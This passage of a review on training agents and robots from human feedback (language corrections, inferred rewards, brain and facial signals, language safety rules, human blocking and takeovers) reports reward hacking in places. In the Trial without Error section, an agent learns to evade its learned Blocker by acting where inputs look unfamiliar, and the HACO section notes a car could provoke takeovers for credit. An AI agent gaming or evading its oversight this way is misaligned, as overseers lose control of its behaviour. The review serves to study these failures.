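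It is less clear that the words caused the gain. The captioning network writes its advice from the same frame that the second network receives, so during play the text adds no information to the picture. The gain could come from the human moves in the training examples. A network trained on those moves without the explanations would have shown whether the explanations helped, but Tasrin and colleagues compared their system only with a learner that had no human data.

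In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to use corrections given in words. The policy attempts a task, receives a correction, and tries again with the instruction, its earlier attempts and all the corrections so far as input. Its weights stay fixed during these attempts. It has learned beforehand, on many other tasks, how to change its behaviour in response to corrections, which is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

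The method uses the task reward only during that preparation. For each training task, reinforcement learning on the reward first produces an expert policy. The policy being trained then attempts the task, a program writes a correction, and the expert labels every state in the attempt with the action it would have taken. The policy trains to imitate those labels and attempts the task again with the correction in its input. Because the training states come from the policy's own attempts, it learns to recover from the mistakes it makes.

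In one of the two test environments, the policy has to find an object in a building with six rooms and carry it to a coloured square. It can't see through closed doors. The instruction might be "Move green triangle to green square", and the correction gives the first step that the policy failed to complete, such as "enter the blue room". In the other, a simulated gripper pushes a block towards a spot that the instruction describes only roughly, and corrections take forms such as "Move a little left". Completion on new tasks rose with the number of corrections:

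| Corrections received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying objects between rooms | 6.6% | 46% | 65% | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Pushing a block | 65% | 80% | 84% | 85% | 88% | 90% |

Both rows measure partial progress, not success rates. The first gives the share of five steps completed, so a policy that always completed four steps but never delivered the object would score 80%. The second gives how much of the block's distance to the target the policy closed. A learner trained from scratch on the reward needed more than 1,000 attempts at a new task to reach a level similar to that of the policy after five corrections, though it did better in the end. A policy that received all five steps at once, as one long instruction, completed 73% of them. The policy given corrections matched that after three corrections and beat it after four.

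Co-Reyes and colleagues also varied what the corrections contained. In the building, completion was 82% after five corrections that named the next step, 56% after five that gave only a compass direction, and 9% after five that indicated only whether the policy was in the right room. Replacing the correction with the attempt's total reward also worked poorly there, although it worked reasonably well for pushing blocks.

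This is good evidence that a correction can help a policy far more than a score, but the setting favours corrections. The program that writes them has access to what is behind every door, which the policy can't observe, and a score doesn't indicate which door to open. The advantage over a score was smaller in the block task, where the policy can observe everything except the exact target. The corrections were also typed sentences from a hand-written grammar and were always accurate, so the results don't show how the policy would handle a person who hesitates, digresses or makes mistakes.

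### Working out the reward from a remark

People's actual comments are much messier. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game. The learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. About 63% of rounds contained praise or criticism of what the learner had just done ("Not a good move"), 34% contained descriptions ("I think Yellow is bad"), and only 6% told the learner what it should have done ("Top left would have been better"). Teachers tended to give descriptions early on and switch to praise as the learner improved. The kind of feedback people give evidently depends on the learner's current ability, as does the amount of approval, which MacGlashan and colleagues studied.

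To learn from such messages, Sumers and colleagues assume that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of features, such as being a blue square. Each message gives two things, a sentiment score ζ and a list f of the features it is about. The learner then looks for weights w that explain the sentiment:

$$\zeta = \mathbf{f}^\top w + \text{noise}$$

A word-list program calculates the score, and f depends on the kind of message. A description refers to the features it names, "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and praise or criticism refers to everything the learner collected in the round.

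Take "The light-blue squares are high valued", which scores +13 and refers to one feature. The learner starts with a guess of 0 for that feature's weight, with a variance of 25, and treats the score as a measurement with a variance of 0.5. The standard formula for combining a guess with a measurement gives

$$w_{\text{blue square}} = \frac{25}{25 + 0.5} \times 13 \approx 12.7$$

After one sentence, the new value has almost completely replaced the initial guess, and it exceeds 10, the most any shape in the game is worth. This overestimate does little harm when the learner only has to choose between corners, but it would matter if somebody added the inferred reward to a task reward, because the size of the inferred reward would then affect which of the two has more influence on the learner's choices.

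Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 more people to teach three versions of the learner. The version just described averaged 34.7% of the best possible score over ten rounds, and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations averaged 35.0%. The third version assumed that mentioning something without any sentiment counts as praise, so "pink circles" means that pink circles are good. It also assumed that whatever a teacher leaves out is worth less. This version averaged 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores.

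The first assumption could be dangerous for the delivery robot. A word list may well score "You passed too close to the child" as neutral because it contains no plainly negative word, and the learner would then take it as praise for passing close to children. Safety complaints are also often negative descriptions, which the trained network misread. These were rare in its training data because teachers in the game mostly described what to collect.

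Comments that mix praise and blame are another problem. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, give the example "the start is good, but the end is bad", and object that a single sentiment score misses the difference. Sumers and colleagues' system splits messages at punctuation, so it would score the two halves separately. But if it classes both halves as comments on the learner's behaviour, it applies each score to the whole attempt rather than to the part it describes. With scores of +13 and −16, the two nearly cancel, and the learner values the whole route at about −1.5.

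Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use a language model to turn a comment into labels for individual positions. The model receives the comment, the list of positions the learner passed through and the locations of some landmarks, and it labels positions good (1) or bad (0). Each position in their grid starts with a 0.5 probability of being good, and a single label moves it to 0.75 or 0.25. If a comment praises the start of a route and criticises the end, the opening positions rise to 0.75, the last ones fall to 0.25, and the middle ones stay at 0.5. The learner then plans the route with the highest total of these values. The model can also label positions that the learner has never visited, as when somebody writes "Go above the clock".

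They tested this with 26 people, each of whom knew a target path that the learner had to discover. After four comments, the learner followed the path exactly in 25.5% of 51 experiments. It never did so when people chose between pairs of routes or gave an overall rating, which the system turned into one sentiment score for the whole route. A learner that received the true label of every position it visited did so in 25.0%. After the first comment, the language learner was ahead of the label-trained learner because people could direct it to places it had not yet been.

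These results depended on telling people how to write. Without guidance, participants wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although the learner could see neither the path nor the star. The exact success rate was then zero, and the remaining error was statistically no different from that with pairwise choices. Two paragraphs of instructions improved the results, but about three in ten of the resulting labels were still wrong. The experiment also did not test the mixed sentence directly, because people in the sentiment group were told to give only an overall rating, such as "horrible" or "amazing". The comparison therefore shows the value of asking for detailed comments and using them, but not how the older method would do with the same comments.

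In another experiment, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared comments with a true task reward. The learner had to turn a Rubik's Cube until the front face showed an orange X, and the reward at each step was the number of the X's five squares that were orange. The learner trained on this reward got stuck at three, probably because turning the cube further would first have spoiled the squares it already had. A learner given ten comments instead, such as one pointing out that the top right corner should be orange instead of red, produced the whole pattern. The researchers did not test comments and reward together.

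### Reward functions written as code

By 2023, language models could write reward functions. *Eureka* (2023) gives a coding model a description of the task and the source code of the environment, and the model writes several candidate reward functions. A separate *fitness function* scores each candidate by measuring success at the task. The system then adds a written reflection on the best candidate and its score to the prompt, and the model writes a new batch. After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring candidate from any round. The rounds are necessary because a first draft may fail to run, or may run but train poor behaviour. The text feedback goes to the model that writes the reward function, while the learner trains on numerical rewards.

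Nothing in this loop preserves what F leaves out. Suppose one draft for the delivery robot rewards only progress towards the address, while another also penalizes passing within a metre of a person, and the second produces a robot that is late more often. If F counts on-time arrivals, the system keeps the first draft, and its reflection steers the next batch the same way. Adding near misses to F would fix this but bring back the exchange-rate problem of reward shaping.

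Text2Reward, by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, came out in the same year and also relied on a predefined way to evaluate the generated rewards. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues note that both projects included a few experiments with written human feedback, but that the researchers wrote it themselves. Later systems, including one from 2025 by Shengjie Sun and colleagues, judge the candidate rewards by people's choices between two behaviours. This removes the need for F but again reduces the person's opinion to one bit. In other work from 2025, language models write rewards for groups of cooperating agents.

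Martín-Urcelay and colleagues doubt the whole approach, arguing that a ready-made fitness function rarely exists, that people find it easier to criticize a result than to state a goal precisely, and that generated code may be wrong. These objections are fair, but the researchers don't consider that an engineer can read code before training starts and check whether it mentions pedestrians at all. This is much harder with a reward that a neural network has learned from comments. Their own method also requires manual work, since somebody has to write a new prompt for each environment, which they compare to designing a reward by hand.

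## Feedback from faces, gaze, brain signals, touch and speech

Writing a useful comment takes time and often some instruction. People also react to machines without meaning to teach them. They wince at a near miss, stare at whatever is about to go wrong, or push a robot arm away from a glass. These signals take little effort to give, but the learner needs a *decoder*, a model that turns video frames or voltages into a training signal, and decoders introduce errors.

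### Facial reactions

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but they knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions.

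Existing software measured facial muscle movements and head pose in each video frame. A neural network used these measurements from a short period around each event to predict which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. It needed some frames from after the event because people often react late. Its input did not include the taxi's position or action, so in principle it could also work for other tasks.

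Even people find these reactions hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three events from best to worst. Their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the true ranking, so they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best researcher ordered 78% of pairs correctly.

The network also did better than guessing on recordings it had not trained on. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used each viewer's face, instead of the task reward, to update its estimate of what the objects were worth. It scored higher than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it settled on an estimate that leads to the best driving. Cui and colleagues did not compare this taxi with one that learned from the points, or from points and faces together, so the experiment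 does not show whether faces speed up ordinary reinforcement learning.

The participants also had nothing else to look at, whereas a parent on a pavement would. Cui and colleagues list another risk for a robot in a busy hospital: people who know that it adapts to their faces could fake a reaction.

### Error signals from the brain

When people see a mistake, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up this *error-related potential* without the person doing anything, although the recordings are very noisy.

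*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used human brain signals to help a simulated robot cross a room full of obstacles. The task reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting something and −1 for any other step. A robot that starts out moving at random hardly ever reaches the goal, as with Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

Each of seven people first watched a robot move at random for 20 minutes while a path-planning program worked out which moves were wrong. These labels trained a decoder of that person's reactions. The person then watched the robot for another 25 minutes, and the decoded reactions trained a small network to predict which actions they would approve of. The person could then leave, and the robot was trained by reinforcement learning on the task reward. The network controlled many of the early attempts, and its share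 fell to zero as training went on.

The method worked for the five people whose decoders were right 60% to 67% of the time and failed for the two at 56% and 57%. Such a small difference can matter because there were only about 1,000 labels in total. If mistakes are independent, a decoder with 60% accuracy needs about 65 labels for an action to give a 95% chance that the majority is right, while one with 56% accuracy needs about 185.

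With a good enough decoder, the robot learned to reach the goal and avoid the obstacles, which it struggled to do from the task reward alone. It also came to perform better than the network that had guided it. Akinola and colleagues used the brain signal only to choose what the robot tried, much like Knox and Stone's control sharing, and the task reward determined what it learned from the attempt. The effect of decoding errors therefore fades during training, but so would the effect of a person's objections to what the reward favours, as with Knox and Stone's trainers.

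*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) added the signal to the reward. A simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. At each step it received a weighted bonus of 1 − p, where p is the decoder's probability that the observer saw an error. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none when it was trained on the sparse task reward alone and 54% when it was trained on a detailed reward written by hand. Most of the decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time.

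But the brain signals came from older recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot, not this simulated arm. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they matched a recorded reaction to a new movement of the arm. If a program chose the recordings by checking whether each movement was a mistake, those checks may have provided much of the training signal.

A follow-up with the same recordings, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the formula to

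$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

An undecided decoder, with p = 0.5, now adds nothing, whereas the earlier formula would have paid half a point before weighting. The results depended heavily on the weight α:

| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
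| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.3, success rose and collisions fell slightly. At 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions and the fewest successes, apparently because it had become too cautious to finish the task. Kim and colleagues conclude that small and moderate weights reduce collisions, but in their data the arm collided more often at 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal. The standard deviations, between 9 and 16, are several times the means, so only the overall pattern deserves much attention. The best weight also differed between experiments. In the earlier study, it was 0.7, the largest of the three tested.

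### Marking what matters in an image

A learner can tell from a reward or a frown how well it did, but not which part of the scene made the action good or bad. If a delivery robot earns approval for taking a wide arc around a child standing next to a red bench, it could learn to steer around children or around red benches. A person can show the robot which one mattered by pointing to it.

Some researchers use eye trackers to record where people look, mostly for systems that learn by imitation. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) let trainers mark regions on the screen instead. Their method, EXPAND, collects a "good" or "bad" label for an action, along with boxes around the objects that matter. In a driving game, software highlighted the cars and lanes, and the trainer only had to deselect the irrelevant ones.

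The system then makes copies of the image x in which everything outside the boxes is blurry:

$$x' = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot G(x)$$

M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, G(x) is a blurred version of the whole image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. (The published formula swaps M and 1 − M, which would blur the objects that matter.) An extra loss penalizes differences between the Q-values for the blurred and original images. The trainer's label for an action also applies to the blurred copies. A "good" label pushes the action's Q-value up to the highest in that state, and a "bad" label pushes it below the alternatives. The learner also does ordinary Q-learning on the task reward.

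Most tests used simulated trainers. In a simple taxi game and in *Pong*, EXPAND needed 35% less experience to play nearly optimally. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than a learner that received only the verdicts. Blurring the whole image did not help and sometimes hurt performance, so the gains depended on where the boxes were. A method adapted from gaze research helped only in *Pong*. It trains a separate network to predict where people would look and hides the rest of the image.

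With real trainers, Guan and colleagues tested only the driving game, running each method three times. In half an hour, trainers averaged 2,405 verdicts when they gave only verdicts and 2,026 when they also marked boxes on the image, so the boxes took little extra time. The learner that received the boxes did significantly better.

However, the method has a safety problem because it treats everything outside the boxes as irrelevant. If a trainer marks the kerb but forgets to mark the child, the extra loss trains the delivery robot to act the same way whether or not it can see her clearly.

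### A push and a sentence

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines physical corrections with language, since either can be ambiguous alone. For example, a driver might nudge the steering wheel of a semi-autonomous car to keep it away from some traffic cones. If the nudge also moves the car away from a puddle, it is unclear which of the two the driver cares about. "Stay away from the cones!" would settle that, but it doesn't specify how far away.

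As in Sumers and colleagues' game, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the car has to infer the weights θ. Let ΔΦ be the change in each feature between the path that the car planned and the path after the push. A standard method for learning from pushes alone updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \Sigma\,\Delta\Phi$$

where Σ sets how far the weights can move. Every feature that the push happened to increase gains weight, including the distance from the puddle.

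QuickLAP uses one language model to list the features that the sentence is about and another to propose a change μᵢ for each of them, with a confidence. A feature on the list gets a large prior variance vᵢ, so its weight can move freely, and any other feature gets a tiny one. The confidence sets the variance sᵢ of the proposed change, which is small when the sentence is specific. Multiplying the probabilities for the push, the sentence and the prior, and finding the most probable weight, gives

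$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i/s_i}{1/v_i + 1/s_i}$$

Suppose the push raises both distances by 1, and that the prior variance vᵢ would be 1 for both features if the driver said nothing. The push alone then adds 1 to both weights. If the driver also mentions the cones, and the language model proposes a change of 2 with a variance of 0.5, the weight on distance from the cones rises by (1 + 4) / (1 + 2), or about 1.67. The puddle's prior variance falls to, say, 0.01, and the sentence yields no proposal for it, so its weight rises by only 0.01. If the driver had shouted a vague "Stay away!", the language models might have listed both features with low confidence, and the push would have had more influence.

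According to Abi Nader and colleagues, QuickLAP cuts the error in the inferred reward by more than 70% compared with pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining the signals. Neither comparison is with sentences alone, so the figure doesn't show how much the push adds to the sentence.

Akinola and colleagues compared their combination of brain signals and task reward with each alone, but Guan and colleagues did not test a learner that received boxes without verdicts.

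Abi Nader and colleagues also ran two user studies, including one in which people drove a simulated car with a gaming wheel. Participants rated QuickLAP as significantly more understandable and collaborative than the alternatives and preferred the behaviour it learned. But the inferred weights determined the whole reward, so these studies don't show what happens when a driver's corrections conflict with a separate task score.

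### One sentence for a frozen policy

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action policies*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Training one again for every new kitchen is expensive. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, therefore asked what a bystander's sentence can do for a policy whose weights stay fixed. They ran two such policies on 90 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and sorted the instructions that led to failures into four types:

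| Type of failure | Example | Share for the two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle one in the row | 47% and 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when the instruction was to take the milk | 25% and 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but moves too far or too weakly | 23% and 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Finishes one step and abandons the next | 5% and 7% |

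Their correction method addresses only execution misalignment. A person watches one failure and writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into an axis, a direction, a rough size and a time window. The system then adds that movement to the policy's actions during the window, and does the same in later attempts at the task. The policy itself doesn't change, so a new task or a moved table needs a new written correction.

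Kwon and colleagues tested spoken-language corrections on a real robot arm after moving its base, giving one sentence for each failing run of ten trials. In each of two conditions, the corrections raised success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24. The arm failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. The researchers had predicted this because those failures came from the plan. They wrote all the corrections themselves, so it is not known how well other people would do.

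In simulation, the corrections rescued 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. But the system applied them only after the policy had failed, so these counts exclude any harm they might do to attempts that would have succeeded. For one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing it, Kwon and colleagues replayed the correction on all 50 attempts. It rescued 5 of the 9 failures but spoiled 8 of the 41 successes, a net loss of 3. The more reliable a policy already is, the more successes a fixed correction can spoil.

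The researchers also did not test whether the policy would succeed if it just tried again. It completed the microwave task 82% of the time, so if its failures were due only to chance, a second try would have rescued about seven of the nine. Another result suggests that lucky rescues were rare. The researchers gave videos of the failures to GPT-5 mini, a model that takes images and text, and asked it for the same kind of correction. Its corrections rescued none of them in up to ten attempts each, although they may have spoiled some attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

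Kwon and colleagues think the person's advantage is in judging how large the miss was and when it happened. They doubt that a stronger model alone would close this gap, citing early tests in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot, got the lift height, approach angle or timing wrong even when it seemed to have interpreted the task correctly.

A model can still give feedback that requires less precision. In RL-VLM-F, by Yufei Wang and colleagues (2024), a vision-language model compares two camera images and picks the one closer to a written goal. Its choices train a reward model, much as people's choices do in RLHF. The model doesn't have to judge distance or timing, but an image of a parcel on a doorstep doesn't show how close the robot came to the child on the way. *Align Anything*, by Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2024), collects both preferences and written critiques for models that work with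 text, images, audio and video.

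## Safety rules and human takeovers in agents and robots

A parent who wants a delivery robot to keep its distance from children can state a rule before it sets out, or take the controls when it comes too close. Both kinds of feedback concern behaviour that the task reward may not measure. An experiment should therefore score violations and task performance separately, and compare both scores with those of the same learner trained on the task reward alone. It should also count violations during training separately from those afterwards, because a robot that now keeps its distance may have passed too close to thousands of children while it was learning.

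A rule can't raise the highest task reward a learner could earn, because it only removes some policies from consideration. If a learner with a rule earns more than one without it, the second learner had not found its best policy. The rule may have made learning easier, or the learners may have differed in some other way.

### Rules in plain English

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test called HazardWorld. In its grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, on a map with lava, water and grass. It sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it. Each attempt comes with a rule written by a crowd worker. Some rules limit how often the agent may step on something, some limit how close it may get to something, and some depend on order, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking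 on grass." There are 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for a simulated robot that must reach a goal without bumping into things.

POLCO, the agent that Yang and colleagues designed for this test, consists of two networks. The *constraint interpreter* takes the rule and the agent's current view. It outputs a mask, with a 1 on every forbidden square in view and a 0 elsewhere, and a number h, the number of visits to forbidden squares that the rule allows. For rules about order, it also keeps a record of where the agent has been, so that it can, for example, mark water as forbidden only after the agent has walked on grass.

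The *policy network* receives the view, the mask, h and a second mask that holds, on each forbidden square, the number of visits so far minus h. If the rule allows five steps on lava and the agent has taken two, every lava square in view holds −3, and after a sixth step it holds 1. The agent can still step on lava, but it learns to respect the masks through training. The training algorithm first changes the policy to earn more reward, then moves it to the nearest policy whose expected cost is within the limit. The interpreter supplies the cost at this stage, but its training data came from the true definition of each rule, which somebody had to write.

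For the main test, Yang and colleagues changed the key's value to −3 and gave the agent rules from the same set as before, but in new wording. The agent then trained on the new reward with no penalty from the environment for violations. On the grid, it earned more reward and exceeded the limits less than the baselines, including an agent trained on reward alone. Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the baselines' reward and up to 1.8 times fewer violations.

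These ratios are hard to interpret. Any ratio is large when the baseline earns almost nothing, and the baseline that trained with the rules mostly failed to improve its reward. The reward-only agent also had a different network, which received the text of the rule but no masks, so the comparison mixes the effect of training on the rule with the effect of the network design. On the simulated robot, when the limit was zero visits, the reward-only agent earned the most reward and had very large violations, as one would expect if the rule forbids some of the best routes.

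POLCO's policy kept within the limits throughout its training, but its interpreter had first learned from 5,000 attempts by an agent that moved at random and broke rules. Collecting data this way is harmless on a grid but would be unacceptable with a robot on a pavement.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs no labelled violations. GPT-3.5 shortens the rule to what it forbids, and a program uses templates to describe the agent's situation in words. A smaller language model turns both texts into lists of numbers, and if the lists are similar enough, the method counts a predicted violation. Training then maximizes reward while limiting predicted violations, using a multiplier that rises and falls as in the constrained objective for the delivery robot.

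On the grid, the predictor caught 98% of violations, and 90% of its alarms were correct. In a layout filled with lava except for one winding path, the trained agent broke its rule 3.2 times per attempt. Without GPT-3.5 shortening the rule, the agent broke it 6.8 times per attempt, for a similar reward. Asking GPT-4 directly whether a situation broke the rule gave a worse policy, though models have improved so much since then that this may no longer hold.

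On maps with randomly scattered hazards, the agent with the rule earned more reward than the reward-only agent. Lou and colleagues explain that an attempt ends once the agent has all three objects, so an agent that finishes quickly has fewer chances to break the rule. Finishing quickly also raises the reward, because the objects lose value over time. The reward-only agent could have earned more this way too, but it evidently had not learned to hurry. The rule seems to have helped by giving the agent a second incentive to finish quickly.

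The rules can cover only what the program includes in its description of the situation. If the description leaves out how far the delivery robot is from the child, a rule about distance will never produce a cost.

### Rules about a whole attempt

Whether an agent has broken a rule such as "don't touch lava more than three times" depends on everything it has done. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, trained one network to encode an agent's history and another to encode the rule. Training makes the two encodings similar if the history breaks the rule and dissimilar if it doesn't, so high similarity indicates a violation. In a test, the system caught 98% of violations, and 81% of its alarms were correct.

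An agent that gets a cost only at the moment of violation has trouble working out which earlier steps led to it, so another part of the system assigns smaller costs to the steps before. Under one rule, the agent had 20 health points and lost 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass. The system assigned higher costs to lava than to grass, and the costs rose as the agent came closer to running out of points.

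Dong and colleagues tried the learned cost with three constrained algorithms and compared it with a hand-written true cost, which is 1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 before that. They compared all of these with PPO trained on reward alone:

| Training | Grid: reward | Grid: attempts with a violation | Robot: reward | Robot: attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 2.55 | 88% | 0.23 | 32% |
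| PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | 2.71 | 61% | 0.22 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, learned cost | 2.70 | 28% | 0.23 | 19% |
| CPPO-PID, true cost | 2.00 | 40% | 0.35 | 35% |
| CPPO-PID, learned cost | 2.01 | 28% | 0.36 | 11% |
| FOCOPS, true cost | 1.53 | 58% | −0.63 | 41% |
| FOCOPS, learned cost | 1.52 | 48% | 0.02 | 10% |

This is the clearest comparison of rules stated in words with a reward-only learner, because it reports both reward and violations for every method. The learned cost reduced violations in all six cases, but its effect on reward depended on the algorithm. With PPO-Lagrangian, reward stayed about the same or rose slightly, by less than the variation between runs. On the grid, reward fell by about 20% with CPPO-PID and 40% with FOCOPS. The robot rewards vary too much between runs for their differences to mean much.

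The task also made it unusually easy to combine safety with reward, because a violation ended the attempt and an agent that obeyed the rule had longer to collect objects. The delivery robot doesn't have this incentive to obey, because its trip continues after it passes close to the child.

The learned cost led to fewer violations than the true one mainly because it also penalized steps before a violation. Without these earlier costs, PPO-Lagrangian broke the rule in 56% of attempts on the grid, close to the 61% with the true cost. A hand-written cost that also penalized those steps might do just as well. Even the best agents on the grid broke their rule in more than a quarter of attempts.

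The rules in this experiment also came from templates, so they were tidier than the rules people write. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes translating rules such as "Do not reveal private data" into costs in the same way for agents that act through text.

### Blocking by a person

A person can watch the agent and judge each action, instead of relying on a system to interpret a rule. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn a task this way without causing a single catastrophe. The person watches a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent gets a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, takes over permanently.

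They tested this on three Atari games and chose a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by a person and then the Blocker caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. In *Road Runner*, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

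*Road Runner* was harder because dying at the right moment can increase the reward. The player then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the picture looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

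Similarly, the delivery robot's reward favours going straight, so it would get more reward from any close pass that its blocker failed to detect, and trial and error is an effective way to find such passes.

Saunders and colleagues also tried giving an agent large penalties for catastrophes without blocking them. It learned more slowly than the blocked agent, earned less reward, and never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the catastrophes continued because the agent forgot how to avoid them. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, it no longer receives penalties for them, and further training can undo what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Therefore, if an agent causes no catastrophes with the Blocker in place, that doesn't mean its policy would be safe without it.

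Reward was compared with that of the penalized agent, which had its own problems. This comparison doesn't show how much blocking reduces reward relative to training on the game's score alone.

The human labour needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations for each catastrophe and the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In *Pong*, this was

$$0.8\ \text{seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

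The total was this low because the agent kept attempting catastrophes. Examples take longer to collect as an agent gets better at avoiding them. An agent that had learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt only about one every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year if walking off a ledge in *Montezuma's Revenge* counted as a catastrophe. One of their suggestions was to have the person also explain what made an action catastrophic. Each label would take longer, but the Blocker might need fewer of them.

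### Takeovers that show what to do

When a human takes over the controls, a learning agent finds out what to do as well as what not to do. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained simulated cars using human takeovers and no task reward. They doubt that anyone could write a reward that produces overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation with other drivers.

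Their method, HACO, estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,\hat{a})\big)^2 + I\,\big(Q(s,a_{\text{car}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}})\big)\Big]$$

I is 1 while the person is driving and 0 otherwise, so during a takeover the last term raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the car would have taken. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning without a reward, where â is the action carried out and y is the discounted value of the next state plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The squared term spreads value back to earlier states, so the car learns to prefer actions that lead to situations in which it can drive as the person would.

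With these values alone, the car could learn to cause takeovers. If it steers towards the edge of the road, the person takes over and drives well, and the estimates give the car credit for what follows. Li and colleagues therefore add a cost at the start of each takeover:

$$C = 1 - \cos(a_{\text{car}}, a_{\text{human}})$$

Another network predicts the sum of future costs, and the policy maximizes Q minus this sum, plus the bonus for varied behaviour. Suppose an action consists of steering and acceleration, with braking as negative acceleration. If the car accelerates straight ahead, (0, 1), and the person brakes, (0, −1), the cost is 2. If the person also accelerates but more gently, (0, 0.2), the cost is 0, because the cosine between the two actions depends only on their directions. The cost therefore does not discourage speeding, although the value estimates still favour the gentler action.

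Li and colleagues also tried a fixed cost of 1 for each takeover, which worked less well. People react late, so the car may already be correcting its mistake when they take over, and a fixed cost would then penalize the right action. The cosine cost is small if the car and the person are doing much the same thing.

Li and colleagues report that the cars performed much better and drove much more safely on unfamiliar simulated roads than those trained by reinforcement learning on a reward or by imitation. They also needed far less experience. The imitation learners also copied human driving, so the advantage probably comes from when the person drives. Takeovers happen in situations the car gets itself into, whereas ordinary demonstrations mostly contain situations that good drivers get into. The person also protects the car while it learns, which trial and error alone can't do.

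According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF treats the start of a human takeover as a negative reward, so the person's actions don't have to be nearly optimal. HIL-SERL instead stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and learns from both.

This choice affects performance. If the parent only blocks the straight path, the delivery robot is left with the wide arc, which is safer but often late. If the parent takes over and has the robot cross the road earlier, the robot gets an example of a path that is both safe and on time. If the robot's starting policy also arrives late on some trips, the example can improve both its safety and punctuality scores.

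This supports the claim that safety and performance can improve together if the takeover shows a better action and the learner trains on it. None of these experiments compared blocking with demonstrating at equal human effort, so they don't show how large the difference between the two is in practice. A person who takes over in an emergency may also do something safe but poor for the task, such as braking hard, and a learner that copies this will be safer but slower.

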